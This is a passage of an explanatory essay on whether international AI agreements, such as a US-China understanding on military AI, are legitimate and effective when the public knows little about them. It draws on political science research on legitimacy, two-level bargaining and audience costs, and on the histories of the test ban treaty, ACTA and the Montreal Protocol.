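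In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out what a layperson can use to make that decision: how well the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, and what their credentials, interests and track records are. AI evaluators have short track records, and other experts often can't see the evidence, so laypeople have to rely largely on interests, which are also the easiest for them to look into. A person with no technical training can ask who pays the evaluator, who chose its staff, who can delete a paragraph from its report and who can end the arrangement, and in these cases the evaluators and companies have published many of the answers.

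Citizens also have to decide for themselves when to react. An evaluator can report that a model may have crossed a warning threshold, and a member of Parliament can complain about a refusal, but neither can make voters care. To respond sensibly, voters need a rough idea of what is normal, so they can tell a company protecting a trade secret from one hiding a hazard. They also need to know who could do something about the problem, because anger at the wrong minister gives the right one no reason to change course.

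An evaluator may estimate the probability of a disaster, but the people who would bear the risk should decide how much of it is worth running, and for whose benefit. Thomas Christiano proposed roughly this division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), with citizens choosing society's aims and specialists working out the means. In practice, aims and means are hard to separate. A threshold in a company's safety policy looks technical, for example, but setting it involves choosing how much danger is acceptable.

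Not every citizen has to do all this. If an election ends 52 to 48, slightly more than 2% of voters could reverse the result by changing sides, so a fairly small number of attentive voters can make a government fear losing. If those voters are mostly well-off and well educated, as Delli Carpini and Keeter's results would suggest, the government will learn to worry about their votes in particular.

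## Is an international AI agreement legitimate if most people have never heard of it?

A few attentive voters may keep a government careful, but everyone else has to live with its agreements too, mostly without hearing of them. An obscure agreement has no sociological legitimacy among people who don't know about it. Whether it has normative legitimacy, the actual right to make rules, depends on which theory of legitimacy is right.

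### By the people or for the people

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for respecting a government's decisions. Decisions have input legitimacy if they reflect what the people want, and output legitimacy if they deal effectively with the people's common problems. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Scharpf argued that the European Union had to rely mainly on output legitimacy, because Europeans did not think of themselves as one people and had few parties or newspapers in common. Danes, for example, had little reason to accept the decisions of a European majority.

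Public ignorance is a serious problem for input legitimacy, because people can't instruct their representatives about something they don't know exists. It matters much less for output legitimacy. Few people could name the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it is hard to see why that should count against it. The results of an AI agreement are harder to judge, because scientists can't measure the wars and accidents it has prevented in the way they can measure the ozone layer.

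In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the EU, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials turn demands into decisions competently, answer for what they do, and let outsiders watch and comment. Schmidt argued that a bad process can discredit a good decision, but a good process can't rescue a decision that is useless or unwanted. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a mixed record on throughput. Anyone can read the text, but in January 2023 governments moved the drafting into a group that campaigners could not attend. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had requested the move.

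### Can an international body be democratic?

In *Can international organizations be democratic?*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1999) argued that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in well-run democracies, because the subject is remote from their lives, and an international body puts another layer of officials between them and the decision. Dahl saw such bodies as places where officials bargain, limited mainly by what each leader can get approved at home. He accepted that countries might still join them, but thought they should count the loss of democracy as a disadvantage.

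In *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, a reply in the same book, the economist James Tobin pointed out that member states differ vastly in population and are not all democracies. India, with 1.4 billion people, and Tuvalu, with about ten thousand, each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. Weighting votes by population would treat individuals more equally, but it would give China's unelected government about 250 times the weight of Norway's elected one.

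In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, Andrew Moravcsik objected that critics hold international bodies to an ideal that no country meets. National democracies also leave important decisions to unelected judges and central bankers. This is a fair reply, but a parliament can usually change its central bank's mandate by passing a law, and it cannot rewrite a treaty on its own.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argued in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that it is unrealistic to demand global democracy, but that the consent of states is not enough, because many of the consenting governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. They looked for a standard of legitimacy between the two that would also be easier to meet than justice. People disagree about justice, and if they supported only fully just institutions, they would lose the institutions they need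 to make progress towards it.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must also respect basic human rights, do better than the feasible alternatives and keep to its own stated aims and procedures. Outsiders can check all this only if they have information, so the standard also requires "epistemic virtues", practices that help people find out what the institution is doing and criticise it. People must be able to get the information without unreasonable effort or expense and make sense of it, so putting documents online is not enough. Groups outside the institution must also be able to challenge its goals as well as its performance.

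Most people need not have heard of the institution, but some people outside it must know a great deal about it. This is close to the fire-alarm model of oversight, in which outside groups alert officials to problems, except that the outsiders must also be able to dispute what counts as a problem.

| Standard | Council of Europe convention | Shenzhen understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Fair: parliaments vote on it, though few voters know | Poor: no legislature voted, and one side holds no competitive elections |
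| Output | Unproven, and national defence is excluded | Potentially very large, but nobody outside can check |
| Throughput | Mixed: public text, partly closed drafting | Poor: no text and no known procedure |
| Dahl | Not democratic, but parliaments keep some control | Not democratic, with less control |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Could pass, if outsiders can see how states carry it out | Fails on information, if the standard applies |

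The Shenzhen understanding could eventually surpass the convention in output legitimacy, which comes from results. The convention mostly commits states to principles that many of them already accept, whereas a rule that stopped a machine from starting a war between two nuclear powers could save millions of lives. So far, though, the presidents have produced only a promise.

The last row includes an "if" because Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions that make rules for others. On Bessent's account, the two presidents limited only their own armed forces, and people don't normally need anyone's permission to promise restraint. That defence would fail if Washington and Beijing came to expect other countries to follow the same rule, because they would then be making rules for people who had no say in them.

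### Confidence in bodies that people barely know

Scharpf's distinction was a test of whether authority is justified. Other researchers later used it to study what makes people believe that authority is justified (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2022, *Effects of Institutional Legitimation in International Organizations on Popular Legitimacy*).

Those beliefs rest on little knowledge. In the World Values Survey of 2017–2020, about 42% of people in 51 countries correctly answered a question about the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and about 30% knew where the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has its headquarters. Each question offered three answers, so random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. Yet about half of the people in the same survey had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the UN, and about 40% had that much confidence in the IMF, according to Dellmuth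 and Tallberg's *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (2023).

Some of this confidence may reflect what people think of politics at home. Christopher Anderson found in 1998 that Europeans who knew little about European integration judged it largely on that basis. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of legitimacy, since a person can think that the IMF does its job well and still deny that it has any right to tell governments what to spend.

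In *Legitimacy Politics*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) tested how easily such opinions change. In January 2015 they surveyed 9,673 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A control group rated its confidence in an international organisation from 0 to 10. Everyone else first read a sentence in which civil society organisations, their own government or the organisation itself praised or criticised its democratic character or its success in solving problems. Respondents repeated the exercise for up to four organisations, including the UN, the IMF and the World Trade Organization.

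Praise raised confidence by 0.24 points on average, and criticism lowered it by 0.28. Praise from civil society organisations raised it most, by 0.36, while praise from the organisation itself had no detectable effect. It made no difference whether a message was about democracy or results. These are small changes on an eleven-point scale, but each came from one sentence. But the respondents gave their ratings straight away and heard no reply from the other side, so the effects might be weaker in a real debate.

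Dellmuth and Tallberg also conclude that criticism has a larger effect than praise, but their evidence for this is weak. The average effects differ by less than 0.04 points, and their main reported test compares confidence after criticism with confidence after praise, which would differ even if both had equally large effects. When governments or civil society organisations were speaking, praise had the larger effect. The imbalance seems to come from organisations talking about themselves, since people believed their self-criticism but ignored their self-praise.

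Opinion moved less often on the EU and the North American Free Trade Agreement, which people had been arguing about for years. A new AI body would have no such history, so the first politicians and campaigners to describe it could have considerable influence.

Public confidence in an international AI agreement might also depend on the powers it creates. In May 2019 Dellmuth and Tallberg asked Germans and Americans to choose between invented organisations, and found that greater authority over member states reduced confidence. An agency that could inspect AI laboratories might therefore begin with less public confidence than a forum that only issued reports. However, the organisations' procedures and performance had larger effects than their authority, and an earlier experiment on environmental policy found no negative effect of authority.

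### Do informed people trust these bodies more?

There is little direct evidence on this. In most of their experiments, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that political knowledge and education made no difference to how people reacted to praise and criticism. One exception was that US Democrats who knew more about global politics followed their party's position more closely. However, these results concern how much people's confidence changes, not how high it is to begin with.

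The best-known research on whether knowledge of an institution increases trust in it is about courts. James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Vanessa Baird reported in 1998 that people who knew more about their country's highest court generally supported it more. Knowledge may increase support, but people may also pay more attention to institutions they already respect. Elites know more about international organisations than the public does and tend to have more confidence in them, but they also differ from the public in income, education and career, which could also explain their greater confidence.

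How information changes people's opinion of an agreement presumably depends on what there is to learn. People who read about the Montreal Protocol will probably think better of it, but the Shenzhen understanding has no published terms for them to read.

### Rules that people can recognise

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that good performance does not make power legitimate in the eyes of the people subject to it. Social media gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet many still asked why a handful of companies should decide what everyone sees. In Abiri's view, AI rules need authors whom people accept as speaking for them, and anyone harmed by a decision needs a way to have it reviewed. People must also be able to recognise, anticipate and navigate how they are governed, which Abiri calls familiarity.

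People learn rules partly as they learn a road system, from signs that stay in place and keep their meaning, so publishing everything doesn't make the rules familiar. Abiri therefore recommends plain-language rulebooks, stable categories and public logs of changes. Abiri's practical test is whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what an AI system is doing in their own lives and predict outcomes well enough to act.

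The reasons for a rule must also come in a form that the country already trusts. Here Abiri draws on Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics. She uses the term "civic epistemologies" for the ways a country's public habitually tests the claims of experts and officials. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), a comparison of biotechnology policy, Jasanoff wrote that Americans expected rival experts to argue in public, often in court. The British relied more on trusted individuals with a record of public service, and Germans on committees that represented all the main interests.

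Abiri is writing about rules within a country, and familiarity is harder to achieve between countries. A safety report might satisfy Germans because a balanced commission wrote it, but leave Americans suspicious until a hostile expert had attacked it in front of Congress. A shared agreement would then need a separate explanation in each country, from people trusted there. The governments did explain the Shenzhen understanding separately, but their explanations differed in substance as well as style.

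Abiri recognises that this approach risks "legitimacy-washing", in which officials hold the customary hearings and publish the customary reports without changing anything. An account based on what people believe can't by itself distinguish a sound explanation from a false one presented in a familiar form, so it also needs a standard like Buchanan and Keohane's.

### What happened when governments asked

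Public consultation should make rules more familiar and let people help write them. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how three governments consulted the public on their own AI policies.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Responsible AI |
| Open for | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Nine weeks in 2023 |
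| Outreach | Official notice, speeches at think tanks | Ministry website and social media | Discussion paper, 12 meetings |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Roughly one response per | 1 million people | 700,000 people | 52,000 people |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |
| Visible result | None that officials traced to comments | Final text much like the draft | Written reply, temporary expert group |

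Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the invitation. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. The final version came out six days after the deadline. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but the document does not show where.

The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, which would deter most people without a professional interest. Six days before the deadline for comments, its head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns". The agency's final report advised against immediate restrictions on downloadable models, as many of the anonymous commenters had wanted, but they may never have learned whether they had influenced anyone.

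Australia did better, perhaps partly because of the Robodebt scandal. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that this made Australians more willing to take part. The government replied by describing what it had heard and how it would respond, then set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards.

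Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia. A consultation that draws few responses hasn't necessarily failed, because a single good comment can improve a rule. But when only one person in a million responds, a government can't learn what the public wants, and it won't persuade everyone else that they had a say. Across the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

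### An ignorant public that approves

If a poll found that 80% of Americans approved of the Shenzhen understanding but few could describe it, their approval could still be meaningful. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a legitimate institution gives people a reason to comply with its rules regardless of their content, just as club members may follow a rule they find silly because they agreed to the club's procedures. This kind of approval depends more on knowing about the institution than on knowing its rules. People accept court judgments they have never read, for example, because they know roughly how courts work.

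Americans know how a president gains and loses office, but they may not know that the understanding has no published text and no known means of verification. A pollster could tell half of a sample these facts and compare approval in the two halves. If approval barely fell, the public's ignorance would be fairly harmless. If it collapsed, people would have been approving of an imagined agreement, and neither president could fairly claim their support.

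### An informed public with no seat at the table

If a military AI system set off a war between the United States and China, Japan would be in danger from the first day because it hosts American bases. A Japanese voter who had read every available account of the Shenzhen meeting would understand this risk better, but would have no direct way to reduce it, because the voter can't remove either country's president.

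Even if Japan needs no say in whether the two governments restrain themselves, it has an interest in what their promise covers. If they agreed that a small strike in the East China Sea was not a "major" operation, Japan would bear much of the risk of that definition. Japan can at least press its case as an American ally, but many governments have no such access. In 2024, a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven prominent international AI initiatives.

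In those countries, teaching people about AI agreements would not increase input legitimacy unless their governments also took part in the talks. It might even lower sociological legitimacy, because people would learn that others had decided for them. Dellmuth and Tallberg cite a 2011 study by Tana Johnson, who found that the public thinks less of international organisations that give major states special privileges.

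### Publics under authoritarian governments

China's government took part, but its citizens can't replace it, so on Buchanan and Keohane's view its consent doesn't count as theirs. Keohane later adapted the standard for places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, but this doesn't cover China, which has a strong government.

Many Chinese people may still regard their government's agreements as legitimate. Abiri cites an experiment in which Fu, Xu and Zhang found that giving a policy legal form made it seem more legitimate to Chinese respondents, even when the policy was censorship of online speech. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. However, surveys in China need careful reading because direct questions can overstate support for the regime. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg estimated in 2019 that they do so by about 25 percentage points, using a technique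 that lets people conceal their individual answers. Most experiments on international organisations have also taken place in Western democracies, and *Public opinion and international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2025) calls for work elsewhere.

Even sincere approval may not show that an agreement is legitimate. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification does not count in its favour if the power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. A citizen who has read only Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, and could find no other, is in roughly that position.

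Authoritarian governments do sometimes listen. China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, took comments for a month and issued a noticeably softer version in July. That seems a bigger change than Colombia made, though the pressure probably came largely from companies and scholars. But the regulator could have ignored them without losing an election or a court case. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people can effectively challenge decisions about AI only if they can organise, power is divided and they have independent sources of information. They were writing about AI companies, but Chinese citizens who wanted to challenge their government's military AI policy would lack all three.

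Excluding China from an agreement on military AI because its public has not democratically consented would make no one safer, including Chinese citizens. The case for including China depends on the agreement's results. Outsiders would have to judge those results on behalf of the Chinese public as well as their own.

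## Do agreements work better when the public understands them?

An AI agreement works if it changes how governments behave in ways that make people safer. Public understanding could help at five stages. Worried citizens can get a subject onto the agenda before talks begin. Negotiators will bargain differently if they expect voters or legislators at home to reject a deal, and those voters and legislators then help decide whether their country accepts it. Later, people can press their government to keep its word, and the next government to keep the agreements it inherits. But public attention can also wreck a good deal, and some treaties have succeeded with very little of it.

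### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared international negotiation to a game at two tables. A national leader faces foreign counterparts at one table and party figures, officials and interest groups at the other. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would win approval at home. Approval might mean a two-thirds vote of the US Senate, trade unions cooperating with an austerity programme, or generals accepting a limit on their weapons. Two countries can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

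Suppose two countries are negotiating how much inspection of AI laboratories to allow, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (inspectors can go anywhere at any time). Country A will ratify anything from 4 to 10, because its voters distrust Country B. Country B will ratify anything from 0 to 6, because its generals want to protect their secrets. A deal must lie between 4 and 6, and if the negotiators split the difference, they will settle on 5. The table shows what happens when Country A's voters become alarmed or misread the terms.

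| Situation | A ratifies | B ratifies | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| A's voters fear that B will cheat | 6 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 6 only |
| That fear grows | 7 to 10 | 0 to 6 | None |
| A's voters fear having no agreement at all | 2 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| A's voters think the terms are 3 points weaker than they are | 7 to 10 | 0 to 6 | None |
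| A's voters think the terms are 3 points stricter than they are | 1 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 1 to 6 |

A moderate fear of cheating helps A, because B has to accept 6 when it might otherwise have got 5. American negotiators used this kind of pressure in the 1970s, when they warned Panama several times that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. But if the fear grows a little more, A and B can't reach a deal.

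Misreading the terms can do the same damage, even when A's voters would have been satisfied with the deal if they had understood it. The opposite mistake would let A ratify inspections at 2 that its voters believe are at 5. But those voters would have reason to turn against the agreement when they found out, and B would then have reason to doubt A's next promise.

Voters' alarm or mistakes can also make a deal possible. If A's minimum had been 7 from the start, the two ranges would not have overlapped. A deal between 5 and 6 would become possible if A's voters then grew alarmed at having no rules and lowered their minimum to 5. It would also become possible if they wrongly thought the terms were two points stricter than they were.

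Putnam also showed that disagreement at home can make an international agreement easier. The talks might produce either an inspection treaty or a cap on computing power. If 45% of A's voters would accept only inspections, 45% only the cap, and 10% either, each treaty would win 55% of the vote. If 90% would accept only inspections and 10% either, the cap would win 10%, and A's negotiators would lose an option. A campaign that taught everyone to want the same treaty could therefore make agreement harder.

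Some agreements have depended on the public not knowing what its leaders wanted. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a stimulus worth 1% of its national product, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant, but according to Putnam he privately wanted the stimulus and would have struggled to get it past his finance ministry and coalition partners without foreign pressure. Both governments kept their promises. But the pretence slightly weakened democratic oversight, because Germans who believed that foreigners had forced the policy on Schmidt could not properly judge him for choosing it.

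Leaders who face little pressure at home can agree to more, but they can't convincingly tell the other side that their public forbids a concession. This should put Xi at a disadvantage against an American president. On military AI, though, American opinion may not constrain a president much either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China and the United States, found that publics were not categorically opposed to military uses.

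### Do voters punish broken promises?

The other side also needs to believe that a government will do what it agreed to. Putnam distinguished leaders who choose to break a promise from those who can't get it approved at home. Public opinion might deter leaders from choosing to break one. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who make a public threat and then back down face "audience costs", because their own citizens think less of them. Foreign governments that know this should take such threats more seriously, and the same reasoning could apply to promises.

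Historical records are a poor test of whether the public punishes leaders who back down, because leaders who expect punishment will avoid backing down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) reports survey experiments designed to avoid this problem. In one, which *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz, 2009) describes in detail, 1,127 American adults read about one country invading another. Half read that the president stayed out, and half that the president threatened to act but did nothing. The invader won in both versions. Among those who read that the president stayed out, 33% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 49% of those who read about the empty threat.

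Politicians seem to expect voters to disapprove of empty threats. In 2006 Tomz and three students gave a similar story to 47 British members of Parliament. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59% thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read about a prime minister who stayed out. Because the sample was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66 points, but even 19 points is a sizeable effect.

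Foreigners can also see that a leader who backs down from a threat loses support at home, at least when someone describes the situation to them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatened an American military base and then backed down. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if there had been no threat, and it made little difference whether the leader was a dictator or an elected politician. Real governments may pay less attention to an adversary's politics at home. Takei and colleagues cite historians' evidence that Nikita Khrushchev gave little weight to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis.

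An AI agreement is more like a promise of restraint than a threat. Jack Levy and colleagues reported in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* that leaders also lose support when they promise to stay out of a conflict and then go in, though they lose less than when they make an empty threat. Chaudoin (2014) found in *Promises or Policies?* that people who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little to news that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Only people with no opinion on trade cared about the broken promise. This is a problem for the idea that an informed public enforces agreements, because people who learn more about a subject may form a view on it and then judge the policy instead of the promise.

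The most useful evidence for AI agreements comes from research on the Paris climate agreement, which has no penalties for countries that miss their targets. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz described a future in which the United States had promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. They varied what the United States did next and whether other countries said it should be ashamed.

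| What the US did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that did a fifth of what it had promised got most of the approval it would have got for keeping its promise in full. Criticism from abroad made the difference between partial and full compliance clearer to voters. If other countries criticised the United States only when it fell short, full compliance earned about 30 points more approval than partial compliance, instead of 9. The American government could reduce its loss of approval from 22 points to 8 by apologising and promising to do more.

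These participants were unusually well informed. They had just read what their government had promised and done, and the main analysis left out anyone who got more than a fifth of the comprehension questions wrong. Tingley and Tomz found similar results when they included those people, but those people had also just read the facts. In real life, many people would never hear the criticism, and Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs depend on a free press to tell people how a policy turned out.

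A simple target can make up for some of what voters don't know. Casler, Clark and Zucker argue in *Do Pledges Bind?* (2024) that people can grasp whether their country is on track to meet its climate goals without understanding climate policy. In one experiment, the researchers described a president's policies as generally good for the climate, and told some participants that the policies would also help the country meet its climate goals. Those participants approved of the president more. Casler and colleagues expect the effect to weaken when a pledge is vague. The Shenzhen understanding is vague. Violations would be much easier to see under a rule that a named officer must approve every strike and record how long the review took.

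A well-publicised agreement may not survive a change of government. Casler and colleagues expect voters to punish leaders who abandon inherited pledges, and in their experiments both Republicans and Democrats disapproved of missing the American target. But this disapproval did not change which candidate Republicans chose. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. Well-known agreements can become party symbols, and a new president may then gain by withdrawing from them.

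### People with a reason to watch

A government may worry more about a small group that monitors an agreement closely than about millions who don't. In *Why Comply?* (2005), Xinyuan Dai modelled a government choosing between domestic groups that gain from compliance and groups that lose. Each group's influence depends on how many votes it can sway and how well it can tell what the government is doing. Dai argued in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006) that elections therefore don't always help, because their effect depends on who gains and who loses. An elected government may be willing to break a treaty if its most powerful supporters lose from it.

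The theory helps explain why international bodies publish compliance reports even though other governments often do nothing about them. Dai (2009), in *Compliance mechanisms*, looked for the answer inside countries, where campaigners and opposition politicians can use the reports. Under an AI treaty, the best watchers might be companies, because a developer that has spent three months on a required safety test has a strong reason to report a competitor that skipped it.

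Beth Simmons found something similar for human rights treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Ratification can put a right on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and encourage people to organise. The effects were largest in countries that were neither stable democracies, where people already had most of the rights, nor firm dictatorships, where people could do little to claim them. By this reasoning, Chinese citizens could do little to hold their government to an AI treaty.

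Chaudoin argued in a working paper, highlighted by the international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2013), that when an international institution calls for compliance, groups harmed by it will mobilise as well as those that benefit. AI companies that would lose from a treaty have more money than most of the groups that would gain. Wider public attention might balance this, but *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* argues that the general voters who join the audience for an obscure issue tend to be less informed and more concerned with national honour than the interest groups and attentive citizens who made up the original audience.

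### The test ban

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's bones. Parents in St Louis, Missouri, sent researchers hundreds of thousands of baby teeth to test for it. These people helped make testing a subject that governments could not ignore, even though few of them could have designed a treaty.

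The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958 and got stuck on inspections, as in the worked example. In early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. President John F. Kennedy could hardly go lower, because many senators already thought seven too few. That July the negotiators solved the problem in less than two weeks by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Countries could detect most other tests from a distance, so the treaty didn't need inspections.

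The Senate's consent was uncertain. In early August Kennedy told his advisers that letters to Congress were running about fifteen to one against the treaty. His administration worked with Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, on a public campaign for it. Kennedy also had to win over the heads of the armed forces, who wanted a vigorous programme of underground testing in return for their support. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) describes this kind of bargain, in which presidents whom the public suspects of being soft make concessions to gain the endorsement of better-informed legislators. The Senate consented in September by 80 votes to 19.

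The treaty led to a sharp decline in fallout, which was what the public had most wanted. It did much less to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and the protest movement shrank as fallout declined. Governments did not adopt a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. An AI agreement could follow the same course if it stopped the harms people can see, because governments would then face less pressure to deal with the others.

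### The treaty that protesters stopped

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was meant to strengthen action against fake goods and online piracy. The United States, Japan, the European Union and several other governments began formal talks in 2008 and kept the drafts secret. Until the negotiators published a draft in April 2010, critics learned much of what they knew from leaks. The European Parliament still passed a resolution welcoming the agreement in November 2010, by 331 votes to 294.

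Opposition grew quickly after the European Union signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) in January 2012. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated, first in Poland and then across Europe, and about 2.8 million signed a petition against it. In July the European Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Japan is the only signatory that ratified the agreement, so it never came into force.

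Some protesters believed that ACTA would make internet providers cut off people who repeatedly shared pirated files. Negotiators had discussed such measures, and leaked material mentioned them, but the final text did not require them. In the terms of the worked example, part of the public thought the agreement was stricter than it was. This does not make the rejection a mistake, since lawyers who had read the final text also objected to its vague language about criminal penalties and cooperation between companies, and the Parliament's own adviser on the agreement concluded that the threat to civil liberties outweighed the benefits.

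The secrecy probably contributed to the misreading, because people who can't see a text will rely on leaks and guesses. Secrecy may have helped the negotiators reach agreement, but it left them with little idea of what voters would accept. A military AI agreement based on a few remarks by officials could have the same problem once it needs a law or a budget.

### The treaty that few people know

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is probably the best counterexample to the claim that good agreements need public understanding. Few people could name it, yet the protocol and its later amendments have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals they control, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

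The public, though, started the move towards international limits. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Richard Benedick, who later led the American negotiators, wrote that the US market for these sprays fell by nearly two thirds even before regulation took effect. Shoppers were responding to one simple fact about spray cans. The government banned most of the sprays in 1978. By 1986 American producers feared more rules at home that their foreign competitors would escape, so they publicly supported international limits and helped bring them about.

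The Kigali amendment of 2016 is a purer test. It cuts the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced older chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners but trap heat in the atmosphere. Full compliance could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. There were no mass protests for or against the amendment, and most voters have presumably never heard of it. American manufacturers wanted it because they had developed substitutes to sell. It also survived changes of government in America much better than the far more famous Paris agreement. Barack Obama's administration negotiated it, Donald Trump signed a law in 2020 that made similar cuts, and the Senate consented to it under Joe Biden in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

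Specialists also enforce the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using it. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

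The treaty therefore worked without much public understanding, but conditions were favourable. Only a few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Most importantly, anyone with the right instruments can measure a gas in the air. Outsiders checking a promise about military AI would depend much more on whether people inside the armed forces were willing to talk.

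### The case for closed doors

If specialists can run a treaty, perhaps they should also negotiate it in private. Professional diplomats tend to value secrecy, and Putnam suggested this is partly because publicity often brings in people who don't much mind if the talks fail, which narrows the range of deals a country could approve at home. In the 1980s, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to exchange arms for hostages, but the deal collapsed as soon as people heard about it, which many would consider a good result.

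David Stasavage gave a more general argument in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004). Constituents often can't tell whether a negotiator shares their interests. When they can watch the talks, the negotiator may take an uncompromising position to prove loyalty, even if private information suggests that a compromise would serve constituents better. Closed talks remove this incentive, so the negotiator can compromise more easily, but can also more easily betray constituents. Stasavage found support for this argument in eighteenth-century disputes over opening parliaments to the public and in the later dispute over meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers.

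Negotiators may also want to look skilled. In the model in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, negotiators differ in how well they read their opponents, and the less skilled ones bargain more aggressively to hide their weakness when their employers can watch. A minister who knows little about AI might well do the same when negotiating on camera.

Holding negotiations in public may push the bargaining into private settings. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which draws on three decades of EU Council meetings, argues that public sessions give ministers a reason to shift sensitive discussions to informal breaks. Citizens would then see more speeches but learn less about how their governments reached the decision.

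Secrecy can also do harm, often to people outside the negotiations. The World Trade Organization encourages governments to settle disputes in private, and *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that this gives them opportunities to strike deals at other countries' expense. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that people competing for a share of the gains used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. Outcomes were more equal when all messages had to be public. But the participants were bargaining for themselves and had no voters to impress, so the experiment provides little evidence about posturing.

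The argument for secrecy is also much stronger for the talks than for the result. Stasavage's model doesn't require governments to hide a finished agreement, and if they do, voters can't notice when someone breaks it. The test ban negotiators met in private for less than two weeks, and then senators and the public had about two months to read and argue about a short text. ACTA's negotiators kept their drafts secret for years, which gave critics time to imagine the worst. The Shenzhen talks were private, and the result is still largely private. Withholding the result gives up most of the benefits of publicity with no obvious gain in bargaining.

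### Public pressure in 2026

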